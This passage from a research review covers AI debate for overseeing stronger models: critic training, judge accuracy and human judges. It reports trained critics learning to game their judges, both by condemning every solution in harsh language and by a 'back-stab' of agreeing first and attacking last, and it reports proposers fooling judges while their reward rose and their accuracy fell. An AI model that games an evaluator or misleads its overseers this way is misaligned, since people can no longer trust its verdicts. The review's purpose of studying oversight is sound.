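To remedy this, the prompt limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess. The limit did not apply to the solution or to private reasoning, so the critic could still search for errors at length. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues now expect debate training to result in judge hacking unless something restrains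 the players. In a concurrent study with Qwen debaters, the critic did learn to exploit its judge.

A 150-word limit is too short to explain some errors, particularly to a judge that can't solve the problem. The limit might therefore contribute to the stubbornness that Kenton and colleagues suspect, since a judge may be right not to reject a full page of algebra over two sentences of objection. However, their runs with different limits reached similar peak accuracy, which is some evidence against this. If brevity had held the critic back, 150 words should have been noticeably better than 50. A better test, missing from their experiments, would use much longer critiques and a judge that isn't swayed by their length.

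## Critics optimised against open-weight judges

Kenton and colleagues used a word limit to restrain their critic. Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau (2026) allowed theirs much longer turns, up to 768 tokens each, and it learned to persuade the judge to reject correct solutions. The proposer still got better at mathematics. Soon afterwards, Gould, Martin, Aristizabal, Marshall and Pfau of Arcadia Alignment tested whether optimising the critic helped, and found no measurable benefit. The Wells and Gould teams both used open-weight judges, which anyone can download and run.

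### Two turns, four turns and two judges

Wells and colleagues took questions from the harder levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. They trained one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, as both proposer and critic. In the two-turn protocol, the proposer writes a solution, the critic responds and the judge decides. The four-turn protocol adds a rebuttal from the proposer and a final reply from the critic, so the critic speaks last in both protocols.

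The weak judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Wells and colleagues repeated the runs with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a judge as strong as the debaters were at the start. They compared debate with RLVR and with a version of consultancy in which the proposer's solution goes to the judge with no critic.

With the weak judge, the proposer's accuracy on held-out questions was lowest under consultancy, higher under both debate protocols, and highest under RLVR, as predicted. With the stronger judge, the four accuracy curves were hard to tell apart. That judge could classify solutions almost perfectly from the start of training, so a critic had little to add.

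The ordering comes from a single random seed. Wells and colleagues also say they spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than for consultancy, and they describe the results as signs of life. A run of 100 steps cost about $250, so they could have afforded a few more seeds, which would have made the ordering much more convincing.

Some of the improvement may come from learning to finish a solution within the 768-token limit. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model had largely mastered MATH before training, and they think Wells and colleagues used the limit to weaken it. Plesner and colleagues similarly couldn't fully separate better formatting from better code in their programming experiments, because early responses often ran out of room. Learning to be brief could explain why accuracy rose in every run, including consultancy, but it doesn't so easily explain why debate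 did better than consultancy.

### How the critic learned to object

Wells and colleagues also tracked the judge's accuracy on the solutions. In the four-turn run with the weak judge, accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the stronger judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

Wells and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It typically complained that a solution "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof", whether or not the solution had an error. In the four-turn protocol, the critic also learned to agree with the solution in its first reply and attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer. They call this a back-stab.

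They blame the rules of the game for both habits. The critic is rewarded for getting the solution rejected, even when the solution is right, and it always speaks last. They suggest penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. Simultaneous statements would prevent the back-stab. The penalty is harder to apply, because the judge would probably have to decide which objections are spurious, and the critic has already fooled that judge.

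The way they calculated the critic's advantages may have made things worse. For each question they ran eight complete debates and compared the eight critics' rewards, although each critic was responding to a different solution. Since the game is zero-sum, each critic's advantage was just the proposer's with the sign reversed, so a critic that happened to face a bad solution got credit for whatever it had written. Kenton and colleagues compared several critiques of the same solution, which removes this kind of luck. A critic trained on the noisier comparison would probably learn a general-purpose attack more easily than a specific one.

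### Wrong about the level, right about the order

A proposer can learn even from a judge that rejects most of its correct work, because grouped training subtracts the group's average reward, so each solution's reward counts only relative to the others.

Suppose the proposer writes eight solutions to one question, four right and four wrong, and the judge gives each a probability of being correct. After the critic's attacks, the right solutions score 0.35, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.25, and the wrong ones score 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05. If a score below 0.5 counts as a rejection, the judge rejects all eight, including the four right ones. The average score is 0.20, so the right solutions are 0.05 to 0.15 above average and the wrong ones are 0.05 to 0.15 below it. Training on these differences reinforces every right solution and discourages every wrong one.

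Adding 0.5 to all eight scores would make the judge accept everything but leave the differences between the scores unchanged. The judge's scores can therefore all be much too high or much too low and still be informative about their order.

A critic that attacks every solution in the same way lowers the whole group's scores equally, and the subtraction removes the shift. An inconsistent critic would do more damage to the proposer's training, because a right solution that drew a harsh critique could score below a wrong one that drew a mild critique. This may partly explain why accuracy kept rising after the critic had settled on its harsh style, although Wells and colleagues didn't test it.

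A judge's errors matter more when it gives each solution a single yes or no. The table shows four hypothetical judges, each evaluating groups of four right and four wrong solutions.

| Judge | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Verdicts that are correct | Groups with eight identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the critic learns | 90% | 30% | 80% | under 1% |
| Harsh | 30% | 5% | 63% | 20% |
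| Extremely harsh | 3% | 0.5% | 51% | 87% |
| Misled | 10% | 15% | 48% | 34% |

The harsh judge rejects 70% of right solutions, but it still accepts right solutions six times as often as wrong ones, and four in five groups contain differing verdicts to learn from. The extremely harsh judge has the same six-to-one ratio, but nearly nine in ten groups are unanimous and contribute nothing. The signal can fail in this way even when the judge favours right solutions, because its verdicts rarely differ within a group. The compressed ranker that Razin and colleagues tested had the same problem with continuous scores.

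Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, helps a little. Rad and colleagues show that the expected gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers is *J*/σ after this division. Going from the first judge in the table to the harsh one, *J* drops from 0.6 to 0.25, but σ drops as well, so the gap falls only from about 1.2 to 0.66. Wells and colleagues subtracted the average without dividing, so their proposer wouldn't have had this benefit.

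The misled judge is more dangerous than the extremely harsh one. Its verdicts are correct almost as often, but it accepts wrong solutions more often than right ones, so training on its verdicts would make the proposer worse. A critic could cause this if its attacks worked better on right solutions than on wrong ones, which might happen if right solutions were longer and gave it more steps to criticise.

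It also matters whether the judge's mistakes come in clusters. Suppose that on each question the critic gets the judge to reject either all of the right solutions or none of them, and that the judge never accepts a wrong one. If the judge rejects 70% of right solutions overall, a formula from Plesner and colleagues implies that 30% of mixed groups keep their comparisons intact, 70% lose them completely, and none have them reversed. Learning would be slow but in the right direction.

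Another advantage of excessive rejection is that the proposer can't easily exploit it. Most wrong answers earn no reward, so the proposer's best chance is still to be right. If the judge accepts too much, the proposer can learn to give wrong answers that earn reward. The smaller of Plesner and colleagues' two AI judges accepted over 90% of correct work but also accepted a lot of wrong work, and the rewards it gave kept rising while the real score of the model being trained fell from a peak of 0.704 to 0.652.

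The judge's verdicts are still unreliable for other purposes. A user who relied on Wells and colleagues' trained debaters to decide whether a solution was correct would often get the wrong answer. The proposer's reward would also be a poor measure of its progress. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, reward rose as accuracy fell. Reward can also fall as accuracy rises, if the critic gets better at attacking correct solutions.

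### Selection in place of training

Wells and colleagues didn't run a version with an untrained critic, so their results can't show whether the critic's learning helped the proposer, hurt it or made no difference. Arcadia Alignment tried to answer this question without training anything, by using best-of-*N* selection. A model writes several responses and keeps the one the judge scores highest, which roughly previews the behaviour that training on the judge's scores would encourage.

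For each question, the team sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater, these more than 52,000 responses cost about $500 per question. The judge reads each exchange and answers with a single word, "yes" or "no", and its score is the probability it assigns to "yes".

Once these samples exist, the team can apply any amount of selection to either player by calculation. If a pool of *N* responses is ranked from worst to best, best-of-*n* picks the one with rank *r* with probability

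(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

The first term is the chance that none of the *n* draws ranks above that response, and the second is the chance that all of them rank below it. With *N* = 50, the top response has a 2% chance of being picked when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10. The ranking is reversed for the critic, because a lower judge score is better for the critic.

For each solution, the team first calculates the judge's expected score when the critic picks the best of *m* critiques. It then ranks the solutions by those scores, applies best-of-*n* for the proposer, and checks how often the selected solution is correct. Raising *m* while holding *n* fixed shows the effect of optimising the critic.

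Best-of-*N* is a weaker optimiser than reinforcement learning, but it still moved the proposer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points. In some settings, ten samples were enough for the proposer to start fooling the judge. The paper cites earlier work by Gao and colleagues, who found that the two methods follow similar curves of accuracy against win rate, but that reinforcement learning goes further along them.

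The main weakness of selection is that it can only choose among things the model already writes. Reinforcement learning can build up a habit that was almost absent at first and carry it from one question to the next, as happened with the all-purpose condemnation used by Wells and colleagues' critic. Arcadia Alignment regards a positive result from selection as necessary but not sufficient for training to work. "Necessary" seems too strong, because a critic might learn to check solutions in a way that none of its first 50 attempts do, and selection would miss that.

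### What critics and rebuttals added

The main experiment used only 28 questions. Ten were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and the rest came from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual grid puzzles, and miniF2F-Lean, a set of problems that require computer-checkable proofs. The team chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 got right on no more than 60% of attempts, to leave room for improvement. It then repeated the analysis on 30 questions picked at random from those that Sonnet got right on some attempts but not all.

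Without a critic, selecting solutions by the judge's score raised accuracy by about 20 points on ARC. On LiveCodeBench it lowered accuracy, even though the proposer won more often. Adding a prompted but unoptimised critic generally improved accuracy, and it reduced judge hacking on LiveCodeBench and Lean.

Optimising the critic on top of that made essentially no difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks, and neither did optimising the rebuttals. This held for other debaters (GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2), for three open-weight judges, and for the 30 random questions. On LiveCodeBench, it also held when the judge could reason before answering.

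Adding a rebuttal helped on LiveCodeBench and ARC but lowered accuracy on Lean, where the proposer won more debates and was right less often. The prompt forbids the proposer to concede, and the judge has to decide in one word whether a proof would pass the checker. The judge may have believed confident defences of broken proofs. Extra thinking also helped most on Lean. A proposer with no opponent and a thinking budget as long as the longest debate did better than debate on Lean, but debate still did better on the other two tasks.

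### Why a small benefit could go unseen

Arcadia Alignment found no measurable benefit, but says its results don't settle whether there is one. With little selection on the proposer, even a perfect critic can't do much, because the proposer has few solutions to choose from. With little selection on the critic, the critic hardly changes how the solutions are ranked. Strong selection on both could have a large effect, but then the estimates depend on a handful of samples. At best-of-10, a pool of 50 critiques carries about as much information as 9.5 equally weighted ones, and at best-of-20 only about five.

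There are also very few questions. Suppose the true effect of optimising the critic varies across questions with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average over 10 questions would then have a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the team could easily miss a 5-point gain. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, debate beat the baseline by only 2.1 points.

The results for individual questions suggest that optimising the critic did have an effect. It helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions and hurt on at least one. The team attributes the difference to whether the critic could find a counterexample, an input on which the program fails. Naming one is the easiest way to convince the judge that a program is wrong, and the critic was just able to do this on the five questions where optimisation helped. On the question where it hurt, the critic worked through test cases without finding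 one that failed, even in its strongest critique.

In one of the printed examples, the program has to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree with *N* arms of length *M*, starting from the centre. The proposer had guessed the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1) from a single sample answer. A weak critique included a test with two arms of length one, which gave 6, the same as the formula, and the judge's score was left at 0.59. A strong critique used the same input but gave 4 as the answer and concluded that the formula was wrong, which brought the score down to zero.

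The team presents this as a successful counterexample, and the formula is wrong for that input. But the right answer is 5, not 4. The first step reaches one of the two ends. From there, each attempt to reach the other end takes two steps and succeeds half the time, so getting there takes four more steps on average. The winning critique reached the right conclusion through a wrong calculation, and a judge answering in one word had no opportunity to redo it. The same mistake, stated as confidently, might have led the judge to reject a correct formula.

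### Why optimising the critic might add nothing

Arcadia Alignment suggests easy questions as one possible explanation for why optimising the critic made no difference. With a critic and a rebuttal, the proposer scored close to the maximum on two of the three tasks, so a better critic had little to improve. *When does debate help a weak judge?* lists ARC-AGI among several datasets that its researchers' models had already saturated. But optimising the critic also made no difference on Lean, where the proposer seems to have had more room to improve, so easy questions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

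The team also suggests that it put too little pressure on the proposer. An untrained critic may be good enough until the proposer learns to beat it, and choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions may not be enough pressure for that to happen. Some accuracy curves were just starting to bend down at the highest levels of selection, as they would if the proposer were beginning to beat the critic.

The best evidence for this explanation is that frozen critics failed in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs. This is consistent with Arcadia Alignment's apparently contradictory result if a frozen critic helps at first but stops helping once the proposer has had many steps to adapt to it. Kenton and colleagues give few details of those runs, so a proper comparison of frozen and trained critics over a long run is still needed.

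The critic's instructions probably matter too. Kenton and colleagues' critic conceded often at first and learned to stop. Arcadia Alignment's prompt gives the critic a purely adversarial role and forbids it to concede from the start, so selection has less to improve.

Another possibility is that the judge's verdict depends too little on the quality of the critique. This is an inference from the two studies, and neither team tested it. An optimised critic does lower the judge's scores, as the drop from 0.59 to zero shows, but critiques chosen to lower the score may do so about equally for right and wrong solutions. If the scores of right solutions fall from 0.7 to 0.5 and those of wrong ones from 0.5 to 0.3, the critic wins more often, but the ranking and the proposer's accuracy stay the same. Wells and colleagues' weak judge seems to have behaved in roughly this way when it was swayed by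 harsh language.

A follow-up analysis of Arcadia Alignment's data fits this inference. It separated averaging extra critiques, which gives a steadier score for each solution, from having the critic search them for the most damaging one. Averaging had a large effect, while searching had very little, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. So a good part of the benefit of "adding a critic" may come from scoring each solution against 50 ordinary critiques. A training run that shows the judge one critique per solution wouldn't get that benefit.

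*RLAC* (2025) describes a system designed so that the quality of the critique matters. Its critic picks the requirement that a piece of text or code is most likely to fail, and an external check decides whether it fails, so the critic gets no reward for a false claim. Experiments that removed parts of the system showed that training the critic was important. This is what one would expect if unchecked claims were the obstacle, but the support is only indirect because the tasks are different.

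Arcadia Alignment could test the inference on its existing samples by measuring how much the optimised critic lowers the judge's scores for right solutions and for wrong ones. If both fall by the same amount on the Lean and LiveCodeBench questions, harder questions and more pressure on the proposer won't make the critic worth optimising against that judge. If the scores for wrong solutions fall further, the critic is helping, and the experiment was probably too small or too easy to show an improvement in accuracy.

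## Judges that check a critique and judges that take its word

Arcadia Alignment's results would make sense if the judge's verdict depended too little on how good the critique was. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied what each of their weak judges did with a critique. They had the judges grade ready-made answers with and without one, and didn't train any models.

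### Five pairs of models

Each of their five pairs had a stronger debater and a weaker judge from the same model family. Three pairs worked on 976 problems from CodeContests+, a collection of competitive-programming tasks with hidden tests. The other two worked on the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid. Some judges could hardly do the task themselves. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles, while its debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%.

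The proposer writes an answer, and the critic, a second copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. Both sides then give two rounds of speeches, writing at the same time in each round, and the judge rules on the answer. In the baseline, open consultancy, the proposer defends its answer without a critic. Elasky and colleagues also ran two shorter formats without the speeches. In one, the judge sees only the answer, as in the RLAIF baseline of the training experiments. In the other, the judge also sees the critic's opening statement.

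They scored the judges by macro-F1. If TP and TN are the numbers of correct answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong answers accepted and correct answers rejected, then

F1 for correct answers = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 for wrong answers = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. A judge that accepts everything when 61% of the answers are correct has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38, because it never identifies a wrong answer. This matters here because a one-sided defence tends to make judges accept more.

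### Fewer wrong answers accepted

The table gives macro-F1 for each judge in three formats. The last column is the critic's own score as a classifier, calculated from how often it agreed with correct answers and how often it agreed with wrong ones.

| Debater / judge | Task | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
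| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for the first three pairs. It made no clear difference for the other two, although the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than 3 to 5 points.

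Debate improved on consultancy mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong programs. The Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted about 61% of them after consultancy and about 33% after debate. It rejected just under 5% of correct programs in both formats, so its Youden index rose from about 0.34 to 0.62. By the earlier sampling arithmetic, a proposer would need about three verdicts of each kind, instead of about ten, to tell correct programs from wrong ones.

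Opus 4.5 was a partial exception. It was too strict when it saw only the answer, and the critic's opening raised its acceptance of correct answers by 33 points and of wrong ones by 8.5. A one-sided defence also made it less strict, but led it to accept more wrong answers than the critic's opening did, raising the share of all its verdicts that wrongly accepted an answer from 16% to almost 28%.

The 14-point gain for the Qwen pair is probably too high. Elasky and colleagues originally told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through a test of its own. When they removed those instructions, the consultancy score rose to 0.77 and the debate score barely changed, so the gain shrank to 7.3 points, which they consider the more reliable estimate. They didn't repeat the puzzle experiments with a simpler prompt, so those gains may be inflated too.

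A commenter on their blog post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, worried that macro-F1 favours judges that accept and reject in balanced proportions, even if they do so at random. The team replied that debate also improved the Youden index wherever it had improved macro-F1. Plain accuracy also rose by about 8 to 11 points for the three pairs that benefited, so the gains were not just a product of the metric.

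### One critique was enough

The judges did about as well when they read only the critic's opening as when they read the whole debate. In the three pairs that benefited, the judges gave the same verdict in both formats on 94% to 99% of answers. The later speeches led the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, to change 104 rejections to acceptances and 28 acceptances to rejections, but its score did not improve.

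A single critique is also much cheaper. For the larger Qwen pair, judging all the programming answers cost about $21 with one critique and $58 with a full debate. Elasky and colleagues limit this finding to grading finished answers. Speeches that don't change verdicts now could still be useful in training, and a rebuttal did help the weakened judge in the Gemini runs.

In a preliminary test on the programming tasks, giving the judge two independent consultants instead of one made no clear difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered the smaller pair's score by 5.6 points. This suggests that having more to read doesn't by itself explain the result.

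### A critic that knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairs with two conditions. First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

This requirement is stricter than it may sound. All the debaters were better at checking answers (76% to 91% success) than at producing them (60% to 74%), including those in the two pairs that gained nothing. The relevant comparison is with the judge. In the first three rows of the table, the critic's score is 0.12 to 0.20 above the answer-only judge's. In the last two rows, it is 0.06 below and about level, respectively.

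Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model on the same transcripts raised the answer-only score from 0.66 to 0.80, but the score after debate was still about 0.84. Debate therefore added about 4 points instead of about 18, and its advantage over consultancy fell from 14 points to 3.3.

A critic no better than the judge could still help if the two made mistakes on different answers. That is less likely when they come from the same model family, as all of these did. Another commenter on the blog post raised this point, and the team said it would test critics and judges from different families.

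### Checking the critique or repeating it

The second condition concerns the judge's behaviour. It has to treat the critique as a claim to verify, and not as testimony to summarise.

To measure this, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge did any work of its own, such as tracing the program or deriving the puzzle's rule. The three judges that benefited from debate had done such work in 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts, depending on the format. The gpt-oss and Qwen3-4B judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. The gpt-oss judge did its own work in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy, 31% after debate and 16% when it saw only the critic's opening. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 67%, 53% and 25%. The gpt-oss judge also checked less when its verdict was wrong, doing some checking in 35% of those cases after consultancy and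 in none after debate.

In one of the successful transcripts, the program has to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, or report that none exists. A node's subtree size is the number of nodes in the branch that starts there, including the node itself. The proposer's program rejected sums below *n*, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge went through the sample inputs and one trivial case, filled in a table of ticks and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic argued from the correct lower bound. The judge derived the bound again and tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, an input that neither debater had used. The smallest sum for three nodes is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program's answer of yes was wrong.

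The critic in this example made an error in its opening statement. It included a test with *n* = 2 and *s* = 2 and marked the program's "Yes" as correct. The smallest sum for two nodes is 3, so the test should have exposed the bug. A judge that believed everything in the opening would have counted the test as evidence for the program.

In a transcript from the gpt-oss pair, the critic was right and the judge ignored it. The program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right answer is 1. The critic named this input, although it misstated what the program would print. The judge then claimed in a table that the program had a special case for 0, which it didn't, and accepted the program with a confidence of 0.99.

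These examples make the second condition plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the first. No person checked the reviewer's labels, and the gpt-oss judge's result is puzzling. If the judge had adopted the critic's opinion, its score would have dropped to the critic's 0.73, but it stayed at 0.79. It must have used some judgment of its own, perhaps in reasoning that the saved transcripts don't include.

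Checking can also go wrong. In one debate the proposer and critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the Qwen3.5-35B judge overruled them, citing a bug that the line just above already prevented. The instruction to build an independent counterexample seems to have encouraged the judge to invent bugs, so the team tried the simpler prompt.

### Two conditions that always came together

The three pairs that benefited met both conditions, and the other two met neither, so the experiment can't show whether one condition would have been enough. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, so both conditions may be signs of general capability. The task may also have affected the results, since both puzzle pairs benefited but only one of the three programming pairs did.

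Five pairs are also very few for finding a pattern. A measure unrelated to debate would still have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successful pairs above the other two. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge this and call their explanation a hypothesis. The experiment with the larger judge is somewhat better evidence for the first condition, because it kept the debaters' answers and speeches the same, but it covers only one pair.

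Pairing judges and critics from different model families would separate the effect of the judge's checking from the effect of the critic's ability. The gpt-oss judge could read critiques from a much better critic, which would show whether a good critic helps a judge that rarely checks. A judge that does check could read critiques from a critic no better than itself.

### Mathematics and a capability floor

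The June 2026 revision of *When does debate help a weak judge?* added olympiad-style mathematics for the two Qwen pairs and the gpt-oss pair. The original post had left mathematics out because, in pilot debates, the models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense, even on problems from the previous few months. As in the Gemini runs, exposing a bad step doesn't help much when the judge has to rule on the final answer.

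On the new problems, debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points for the larger Qwen pair and 6.4 for gpt-oss. The smallest judge again showed no clear gain. The team now reports an improvement in five of eight combinations of pair and task. It also describes a capability floor, which varies by subject, and says that judges below it summarise the critique instead of verifying it.

The gpt-oss result looks less impressive when compared with the answer-only format. Its judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer, 0.682 after consultancy and 0.746 after debate. The one-sided defence had misled the judge, and adding a critic brought the score back to about the answer-only level. Qwen3-4B did worse after a full debate (0.575) than with the answer alone (0.625). Only the larger Qwen pair improved on the answer-only score, from 0.641 to 0.690 with a debate and 0.709 with a single critique. A developer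 choosing a reward would care more about the comparison with the answer-only score, because the proposer's defence can be left out.

The floor is also hard to test as it stands, because the evidence for where it lies is mostly whether debate helped. The gpt-oss judge is below it in programming and apparently above it in mathematics. To predict whether debate will help on a new subject, the team would have to measure the judge's checking on that subject before running the debates. They recommend a similar audit, which involves labeling a small sample, seeing whether the critic classifies it better than the judge does, and reading some transcripts to see whether the judge verifies.

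### A critic that is free to agree

Another debate researcher objected in the comments that a debate isn't adversarial if the critic is allowed to agree, and that "it just sounds like a scaffolded grader". On this view, scalable oversight needs tests in which the two sides oppose each other. The team replied that the format was collaborative by design and that this made the comparison with open consultancy fairer. They plan to train models on both collaborative and adversarial games.

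The name matters little for grading finished answers, but it matters more for what the result implies about training. In these experiments, the critic objected to a correct answer in only about 1% to 2% of all puzzle debates and 3% to 11% of programming debates. The critics that Kenton and colleagues and Wells and colleagues trained learned to object to almost everything, and a judge that copes with an honest critic may not cope with critics like these.

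The team's proposed collaborative rewards would reduce this pressure. When the two sides disagree, the winner gains and the loser loses. When they agree, both lose if they are wrong and otherwise get nothing. If a win and a loss are the same size, objecting to a correct answer has a positive expected reward only if the critic can fool the judge more than half the time. In a zero-sum game, conceding means losing, so a bluff with even a small chance of success is worth trying. The collaborative rewards would therefore discourage bluffing when the judge is fairly good, but not when it is easy to mislead.

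### Earlier results and a later one

The idea of letting both debaters choose their answers came from a suggestion by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In their 2024 experiments, only one debater could choose, and the other had to oppose its answer.

Their results were mixed when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Compared with answering alone, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0 and made Gemini Pro 1.5 worse. Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so the debaters had no advantage over it, which fits the first condition. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect.

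Kenton and colleagues also found that asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict either made no difference or made them less accurate, which doesn't fit well with the second condition. They suspected that weak judges were relying on their own poor reasoning and disregarding better arguments from the debaters. Checking a critique probably helps only if the judge is capable of it. But the two studies are hard to compare directly, because the 2024 study used much older models and its judges chose between two given answers.

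Elasky and Nakasako had also got mostly negative results in February 2026 with smaller models, such as GPT-5-mini debating before GPT-5-nano. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in one. When both proposers were wrong about a programming task, the GPT-5-nano judge reached the right verdict 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after consultancy. They blamed credulous judges, which would fit a capability floor. But the May paper attributes much of the problem on the programming tasks to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been right.

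*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) found that debate was little or no better than a lone judge at spotting sabotaged research.

### What a copied verdict teaches

If a judge always adopts the critic's opinion, the proposer can still learn from the verdicts. Its reward is then the critic's assessment, which was better than the judge's own for three of the five pairs. But the critic learns nothing about the truth. If it is rewarded whenever the judge agrees with it, right and wrong opinions get the same reward and every advantage is zero. If it is rewarded for getting answers rejected, it learns to object every time. The judge adds no information that the critic didn't already have, so nothing corrects the critic when it drifts, and the proposer's reward then gets worse too.

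Most judges will check some critiques and accept the rest unchecked. If a judge checks a share *c* of the critiques, the average difference in reward between a sound objection and a bluff is *c* times what it would be for a judge that always checked. The earlier sampling formula divides by the square of this difference, so a judge that checks one critique in five needs about 25 times as many verdicts as one that checks them all.

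The June update reports how closely three of the judges followed their critics. It gives each judge's recall, roughly the share of cases the judge got right, both when the critic was right and when it was wrong.

| Debater / judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

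These judges overruled a wrong critic about half the time, so the team goes too far in concluding that they were probably just "rubber stamping" despite instructions to verify. A judge that always copied the critic would score 1 in the first column and 0 in the second. The drop may also be partly due to difficulty, since critics tend to be wrong on hard questions, where the judge would struggle anyway.

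The figures also give a rough idea of what a critic could learn if it were rewarded when the judge agreed with it. With the Qwen3.5-35B judge, a right opinion would receive an average reward of 0.875 and a wrong one 0.534, a difference of 0.34. With the gpt-oss judge, the difference would be 0.47, the largest of the three, even though its transcripts showed the least checking after a critic's opening and debate didn't improve its verdicts on code. So a judge can apparently reward a critic for being right even when the critic doesn't improve the judge's verdicts. But these averages come from different questions, whereas training compares critiques of the same answer, so they don't show how much a critic would learn.

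## Human judges and weaker AI judges compared

The judges in the training experiments above were all AI models, and the results carry over to people only if people and models react to arguments in similar ways. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) had warned that a language model may imitate a human judge poorly on subjective questions, where the judge's prior beliefs matter. The same research group, Carro and colleagues, then had both people and models judge the same kind of debate. They asked every judge for an answer before and after the debate to see who changed their mind and in which direction.

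### What people did with a debate

The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, quantum computers and 3D-printed organs. For each topic, Carro and colleagues wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. A participant first said which of two general claims they believed, for example whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading three short rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each required to defend the statement it was given, they chose again.

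The five experiments had 507 participants in total, and the main result comes from 92 of them. Before the debate, 38 of the 92 (41.3%) chose the true statement, and afterwards 53 did (57.6%). Of the 54 who started out wrong, 19 (35%) switched to the true statement, and of the 38 who started out right, four (11%) switched away from it.

Consultancy had a very different effect on another 80 people, whose accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. They changed their answers more often than the people who read debates, switching 41% of their initially wrong answers and 44% of their initially right ones. A single advocate moved them about as easily towards a falsehood as towards the truth. Their average confidence also rose by 16 points, compared with 10 points after a debate.

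The improvement after debate is statistically significant (*p* = .028 after correction for multiple tests). The final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly above chance, because with 92 people the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 68%. The group also started below 50%, so some of the rise could come from people guessing again. But people who guess again should abandon right and wrong answers equally often, and these people abandoned 35% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, a gap of about three standard errors. So there is good evidence that debate moved people towards the truth, but much weaker evidence that it made them reliable.

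People who started with the false general belief went from 20.0% to 44.4%. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different part of the same topic. They got 58.4% right, which isn't significantly above chance either, though Carro and colleagues take it as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. The interval for the difference between the two debate experiments runs from −15 to +13 points, which is too wide to establish that they worked equally well.

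An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern on a more divisive subject. People with mainstream or sceptical views of COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

### Models that already knew the answers

Carro and colleagues gave the debates to eight models, five proprietary and three small open-weight ones. The proprietary models did well before reading anything, probably because the facts were in their training data. GPT-5.2 started at 84.9%, so debate could have raised its accuracy by at most 15.1 points, less than the 16.3 points that people gained.

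It is therefore more informative to look at the share of its wrong answers that each judge corrected and the share of its right answers that it changed to wrong ones. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's counts of changed answers.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% | 35% | 11% |
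| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | 63% | 6% |
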